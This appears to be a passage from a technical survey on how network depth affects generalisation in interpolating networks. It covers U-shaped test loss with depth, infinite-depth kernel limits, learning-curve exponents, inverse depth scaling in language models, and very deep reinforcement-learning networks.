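The parity example shows that the training set and a full description of the algorithm are not enough to determine the error, because two distributions can produce the same training set while the same algorithm has 0% error on one and 50% on the other. An informative bound for an algorithm that learns well therefore needs an assumption about the distribution, which the training set can't fully confirm. For this reason, Gastpar and colleagues recommend studying specific pairs of algorithm and distribution.

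Knowing the exact algorithm and data distribution is still not enough if the proof requires a two-sided bound on the gap between training and test error for every likely training set. Nagarajan and Kolter's tightest bound already uses both. The proof must also either use the fact that the predictor fits this particular sample, as Koehler and colleagues do, or replace the predictor with a surrogate.

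The bound of Koehler and colleagues needs little information about the algorithm. Its main term, B²T/n, contains the norm of the weights, the average squared length of the inputs and the sample size, all of which one can compute or estimate from the training data. But the bound also relies on the assumption that the inputs are Gaussian. Photographs are not Gaussian, and the smoothness assumption behind the minimax rates is too weak for them.

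Testing the network on held-out data avoids all these impossibility results because the held-out cases provide new information about the distribution. Gastpar and colleagues point out, however, that such a test gives little insight into why a network is accurate.

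## Does the theory predict what happens when real interpolating networks are made deeper?

Adding layers can change both how well a network fits its training data and how well it predicts, so we can compare the theorems with experiments only if the networks fit their data equally well at every depth. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021) ran such an experiment in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*.

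### Test loss falls, then rises

The experiments used variants of ResNet trained on 25,000 randomly chosen CIFAR10 images, with random crops and mirror images added. The networks had 10 to 100 layers, with 16, 32 or 64 channels in the first of their four stages. After 500 passes through the data, the training loss was close to zero.

At all three widths, the test loss fell and then rose as depth increased. Wider networks had lower test loss. Nichani and colleagues plot these curves but don't list the depths at which the loss was lowest.

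The deep networks reached near-zero training loss, so they can't have done worse simply because they were hard to train. That explanation is harder to rule out for older results such as *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (2014), where adding layers to networks without shortcut connections eventually raised the error.

Several variations gave consistent results. The test loss also rose with depth when the training set had only 5,000 images. In convolutional networks without shortcuts, accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain depth and approached that of a fully connected network. ResNets with only eight channels did not reach zero training loss even at large depths, and their test loss levelled off without clearly rising.

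The position of the extra layers may account for part of the effect. Beyond 30 layers, every added layer went into the third stage, and in a separate comparison, adding layers there gave a higher test loss than adding them to the first stage. Depth doesn't always hurt in this range. For the ResNets in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, which have fewer parameters per layer, the gap between training and test error shrank as depth increased from 20 to 74 layers. The depth at which extra layers start to hurt evidently depends on the architecture.

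Nichani and colleagues then replaced the trained network with the convolutional neural tangent kernel, which describes an infinitely wide network. This removes the effects of random initial weights and batch normalisation (rescaling each layer's outputs during training). They used 250 planes and 250 trucks from CIFAR10 and no ridge penalty, so the predictor fitted the training labels exactly at every depth. The test loss again fell and then rose as depth increased. They kept the data set small because computing the kernel for 500 layers took about two days.

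### A linear model of the effect

To explain the curve, Nichani and colleagues removed the activation functions. The kernel then compares two images x and x′ through a weighted sum of products of their pixels:

K(x, x′) = Σ Θᵢⱼ·xᵢ·x′ⱼ

Depth affects only the weights Θᵢⱼ. For a single row of pixels and filters of length 3, each layer replaces Θᵢⱼ by

Θᵢ₋₁,ⱼ₋₁ + Θᵢⱼ + Θᵢ₊₁,ⱼ₊₁

and counts entries outside the image as zero. If the network averages over all positions before its last layer, every Θᵢⱼ starts at 1, and the kernel compares only the total brightness of the two images.

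For a row of four pixels, each layer eventually multiplies the weight on a pixel paired with itself by 2.62, on neighbouring pixels by 2.41 and on pixels two apart by 2. The weight on the pair of end pixels stays at 1, so after ten layers that pair counts less than a ten-thousandth as much as a pixel paired with itself. In the limit of infinite depth, the kernel compares the images pixel by pixel and ignores relations between different positions.

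At intermediate depths the kernel combines nearby pixels over a certain distance, and the best depth is the one where that distance suits the images. Nichani and colleagues made this precise by splitting the excess error into bias, which comes from missing part of the signal, and variance, which comes from fitting noise. If β is the vector of correct weights, moving Θ towards the matrix with entries βᵢβⱼ never increases the bias.

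The theory was tested on 100 images of handwritten zeros and ones, which a linear predictor can fit exactly. Training used ten of these images at a time, and the loss was averaged over 20 draws. The loss was U-shaped in depth and lowest near the depth at which Θ was best aligned with β.

The labels had no noise, so the rise in this example is not due to memorising wrong labels. Capacity can't explain it either, because once Θ has full rank, the model can represent every linear function of the pixels. Further layers add no new functions and only change which interpolating function the minimum-norm rule selects.

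The linear model doesn't explain every curve. If the filters wrap around the edges of the image and the network keeps all positions separate at the end, the linear kernel is the same at every depth. The full kernel for the same design still gave a U-shaped test loss, so the activation functions must matter too.

### Infinitely deep networks

In *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022) worked out what happens to infinitely wide, fully connected networks as depth goes to infinity. We can follow the ReLU case with the layer-by-layer formula for the neural tangent kernel. The table gives the kernel's value for two different inputs of length 1, divided by its value for two identical inputs.

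| Hidden layers | Perpendicular inputs (x·x′ = 0) | Similar inputs (x·x′ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Infinitely many | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A network with one hidden layer treats the two pairs very differently, but with 100 layers it barely distinguishes them. In the limit, every training example is equally similar to a new input. Solving the regression with these values gives the same prediction for every new input:

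(sum of the training labels) / (n + 3)

With 600 labels of +1 and 400 of −1, the prediction is 0.2 everywhere except at the training points, where it equals the label.

If the activation function φ averages to zero over a standard Gaussian input z, the kernel between different inputs shrinks to zero instead. The regression prediction is then near zero everywhere except at the training points, so the infinitely deep network, like a network made only of spikes, is useless for regression.

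Classification depends only on the sign of the prediction, which can be correct even when the prediction is tiny. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the result depends on three averages over z: A, the average of φ(z); A′, the average of its derivative φ′(z); and B′, the average of φ′(z)². They scale φ so that φ(z)² averages 1.

| Condition | Infinitely deep classifier | Example of φ(x) |
|---|---|---|
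| A ≠ 0 | Majority vote: the commonest training label, whatever the input | ReLU |
| A = 0 and A′ = 0 | Nearest neighbour | (x² − 1)/√2 |
| A = 0 and A′ ≠ 0 | Vote weighted by distance^(−a) | (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12 |

In the last case the exponent is a = −2·log(A′²)/log(B′). The error rate approaches the lowest possible rate as n grows if a equals d, the dimension of the sphere the inputs lie on. For the cubic in the table, A′² is 1/2 and B′ is 2, so a = 2 and the classifier is optimal for d = 2.

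We can see why a must equal d by grouping the training points into shells around the new input, each twice as far out as the last. Each shell holds about 2^d times as many points as the one inside it, and each of its points has 2^(−a) times the weight. If a is larger than d, the nearest shell dominates and the rule resembles nearest neighbour. If a is smaller, the farthest shell dominates and the rule resembles a majority vote. If a equals d, all shells count about equally, so the few distant shells matter less as the number of shells grows.

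The number of shells grows only like (log n)/d. With a million samples and d = 10, there are about two. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite a logarithmic convergence rate for such classifiers, so the classifiers need very large samples. Their paper leaves open whether networks of finite width and depth can reach the same optimum.

These limits are consistent with Bietti and Bach's result that the eigenvalues of the ReLU kernel decay at the same rate at every finite depth. The exponent in the convergence rate doesn't depend on depth when the number of layers is fixed and the sample grows, but the predictions eventually become useless when the sample is fixed and the number of layers grows.

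### Recommended depth

Zhou and Huo's bound is also U-shaped in depth. Their rule L = n^(1/3) gives 29 layers for 25,000 images, which is within the range that Nichani and colleagues tested, but this agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

- **Other theorems give very different depths.** A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 numbers. For this input dimension, the fixed-width design of Kohler and Langer gives 158 layers if the target has smoothness 1 and 13 if it has smoothness 1,539, the least that Zhou and Huo's theorem allows. The weight-limited convolutional networks of Yang, Feng and Zhou would have about 24,800 layers at smoothness 1.
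- **The theorem guarantees almost nothing at 29 layers.** With filters of three weights, its approximation result needs at least 6,144 layers for inputs of this size. Below that, only the trivial bound on clipped predictions applies.
- **The theorem covers much smaller networks.** The narrowest 18-layer ResNet in the experiment has roughly 700,000 parameters, or 28 per training image.

Changing the width is a stronger test of the theory. The standard capacity bound grows as width squared times depth squared, ignoring logarithms, so doubling either one should hurt test performance equally. In the experiments, doubling the width lowered the test loss, while adding depth beyond the turning point raised it. A bound that depends only on this capacity can't predict both effects.

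If the best depth scales as n^(1/3), it should fall from 29 layers to 17 in the experiment with 5,000 images. Nichani and colleagues could in principle have tested this, but they used the experiment only to show that the rise persists with less data.

### Depth needed to interpolate

The gap is largest for the interpolating constructions. Zhou and Huo's network needs 67,000 layers just to make the spikes for 1,000 samples with ten inputs each. For n = 25,000 samples, the number of layers is of order n^(4/3), or about 730,000 ignoring constant factors. For CIFAR10 images and filters of length 4, the first group of layers alone, which computes one projection of the input, would have 6.3 million. The ResNets interpolate with a few dozen layers at most, because they can store what they memorise in many channels.

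Yang and Yang's memorisation theorem is much closer to the networks used in practice. It requires width times depth to be of order √n, up to logarithms. For 25,000 samples, that is about ten layers of 16 neurons.

In *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, Hertz and Tyrcha (2025) measured how this threshold depends on depth. They trained recurrent networks (whose layers also receive their own previous outputs) to predict the next chord in Bach chorales, and estimated the smallest width at which training could reach a loss of 0.01 bits per output.

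| Hidden layers | Smallest width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 20,890 |
| 2 | 64 | 18,080 |
| 5 | 36 | 15,040 |

Deeper networks therefore need fewer parameters to interpolate, as the capacity theory predicts, but the reduction is smaller than the memorisation theorem would allow. If the interpolation threshold depended only on width times depth, a five-layer network would need 22 neurons per layer, and if it depended only on the number of parameters, the network would need 45. The measured width was 36. In the runs where Hertz and Tyrcha also tracked test loss, the loss reached its minimum early in training and then rose, so further fitting hurt prediction.

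### Convergence rates and measured learning curves

A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples n. Many curves roughly follow a power law, n^(−a), and the exponent a is the measured counterpart of a convergence rate.

*Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019) collects exponents for several tasks. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) covers a ResNet trained on 900 to 9,000 plant images. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025), Čadež and Kim trained networks to recover three physical parameters of a simulated magnet from an image of it. *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra* (2025) covers another regression problem.

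| Task | What falls | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Loss | 0.06–0.09 |
| Machine translation, fixed model size | Error | 0.30–0.36 |
| ImageNet classification | Error rate | 0.3–0.5 |
| Plant images | Error rate | 0.62 |
| Stellar spectra | Squared error | 1.34 |
| Simulated magnets | Squared error | 0.8–2.3 |

Zhou and Huo's exponent of 1/3 is for squared error, so it isn't directly comparable to the similar exponent for ImageNet. A squared-error bound of n^(−1/3) generally guarantees only n^(−1/6) for a classifier's excess error rate. The theorem also gives the same exponent for every target it covers, whereas the measured exponents differ more than tenfold.

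With noisy labels, the exponent of the minimax rate is 2r/(2r + d), which is always below 1. This limit does not apply to the magnet data, because their labels are the exact settings of a simulation. Without noise, accuracy depends on how close the nearest training examples are, and the squared error can fall as fast as n^(−2r/d).

*The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, found that researchers studying deep networks mostly judge the fit of the power law by eye and don't test alternatives. It concluded that the power law is only a good candidate.

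The best evidence on how depth affects error rates in interpolating networks comes from Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*. They trained 19 architectures, including small fully connected networks, ResNet-50 and the 121-layer DenseNet-121, to zero training error on five image data sets at a range of sample sizes. Test error fell roughly as a power of the sample size. The exponent depended mainly on the data set and only weakly on the architecture, and it was smaller for more complex data.

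Čadež and Kim found that, among networks with 16 neurons per layer, those with one or two hidden layers had smaller exponents than those with three to five, which were nearly equal. Greater depth therefore helped rather than hurt, though only at shallow depths and without label noise.

Both studies hold the architecture fixed along each learning curve, so they don't test the formula n^(−min{1−2α, α}), which describes networks whose depth increases with the sample size. They do suggest that a network much deeper than necessary can still improve with data at the usual rate.

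One of Valle-Pérez and Louis's bounds does follow the measured exponent. It uses the probability P that a network with random weights fits the training set, the measure that did best in Zhang and Louis's tests. Each additional example multiplies P by roughly 1 minus the current error rate, so log(1/P) is about the sum of the error rates at all smaller sample sizes. If the error falls like n^(−a) with a below 1, that sum is about n^(1−a)/(1 − a), and dividing by n gives a bound that also falls like n^(−a). For a = 0.35, the bound is about 1.5 times the error. But estimating P requires the training data, so the bound can't be used to predict the exponent for a given depth in advance.

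### What the theorems leave out

The networks in the depth formulas have no shortcut connections, normalisation or data augmentation, and their training examples are independent draws.

In an ordinary network, each layer replaces the output of the previous one, which can erase the differences between inputs, as happens in the infinite-depth ReLU kernel. In a ResNet, shortcuts add each block's input to its output, so an unnecessary block can output something close to zero. Normalisation makes the scale of many weights irrelevant, which weakens any theorem that depends on the size of the weights. Augmentation gives the network many shifted and mirrored copies of each image, which add information but are not new independent samples. Nichani and colleagues used shortcuts, normalisation and augmentation and still found a U-shaped curve of test error against depth, so none of them removes the effect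 of depth in that setting.

The theory's largest omission is probably structure in the data. An ImageNet image at the usual resolution has about 150,000 numbers. The minimax formula gives an exponent of 0.35 if the target depends on all of them and has about 40,000 derivatives, or if it has smoothness 1 and depends on only about four numbers. Neither case describes photographs literally, but the second is closer to the idea that images vary in few relevant ways.

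Some researchers now try to calculate the exponent from the data alone. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts that the exponent for language models is γ/(2β), where γ and β are exponents measured on text, and compares the prediction with learning curves. The formula doesn't include the model's depth.

### Depth in language models

Most of the recent work on depth concerns language models, which generally do not interpolate. To fit its training text exactly, a model would have to give probability 1 to every next token, which is impossible when the same context appears in the text with different next tokens.

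Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted about 200 loss values reconstructed from the Chinchilla models of 2022 with the formula

loss = c₁/width^0.98 + c₂/L^1.2 + c₃/n^0.30 + L₀

Here n is the number of training tokens, the c's are fitted constants, and L₀ is a loss that no amount of data or model size removes. The average error of the fit was 0.4%. The positive L₀ is indirect evidence that these models don't interpolate. This evidence doesn't come from the training loss of the largest models of 2026, but the argument about repeated contexts applies to them too.

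The loss due to limited depth falls roughly like 1/L, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent. The approximation error in Zhou and Huo's theorem also falls like 1/L, but their bound adds a capacity term, L²/n, that grows with depth. The fitted formula has no growing term, so the fit could not have revealed one. Such a term would be tiny for Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, because L²/n equals 1/L only at n^(1/3) layers, or 10,000 for a trillion tokens.

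Liu and colleagues attribute the 1/L scaling to averaging. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers changed a token's internal representation a great deal, while the middle layers each made a similar small change for 99.6% of tokens. These changes shrank in proportion to 1/L in deeper Pythia models. Changes from neighbouring layers were only weakly related, as expected if the layers made separate estimates whose errors partly cancel.

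Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, show how this works in a small model. Each layer makes its own prediction from the same examples, and the model averages them. If A is the average squared error of one layer's prediction and C is the average product of two different layers' errors, the squared error of the model is exactly

C + (A − C)/L

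With A = 0.10 and C = 0.02, ten layers give 0.028 and 100 layers give 0.021. When the task was to average the labels of the two most similar examples, the measured exponents were close to 1. The layers are independent predictors by design, so the experiment shows that averaging can produce the 1/L law, but not that large models learn to work this way.

Other studies also find that later layers contribute little:

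- Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the representation much less than those in the first half. Skipping one of them barely affected the predictions for later tokens. Harder questions did not use more layers.
- Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found that the share of layers doing substantial work stayed about the same in Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.
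- *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) counts 18 effective layers in a 32-layer model and 12 in a 12-layer one. The deeper model was still better, at 2.56 times the number of parameters.

Deeper models generally perform better. Csordás and colleagues found this across 132 open language models, even after accounting for other differences in scale. But in the networks that reach the minimax rate, each layer needs the exact result of the previous one, for example to read the next digits of a stored weight. Most layers of these language models seem to refine a shared estimate instead. None of these studies covers the strongest current systems, which may use their layers differently.

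### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

The largest recent gains from depth come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and observing the results. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals without other rewards. Previous work typically used networks of two to five layers. With shortcut connections and normalisation, increasing the depth from 4 layers to 64 improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. In one humanoid maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers.

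Adding layers was also more efficient than widening them. In three environments, a network with 8 layers of 256 neurons beat every 4-layer network tested, including one with 2,048 neurons per layer. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. A simulated humanoid controlled by a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the goal, while one controlled by a 16-layer network walked upright.

The agents collect new data as they learn and have no fixed training set to interpolate, so these results don't contradict the U-shaped curves. Part of the benefit of depth came from better data. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, gathered by a third network. The deep one did much better than the shallow one when the third network was also deep, but both did poorly when the third network was shallow and explored little.

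The gains also depend on the learning algorithm, since several standard methods improved little or not at all beyond four layers. Extra depth also helped little in preliminary tests on fixed data sets, where a comparison with the theory would be fairer, and four-layer networks were often the best.
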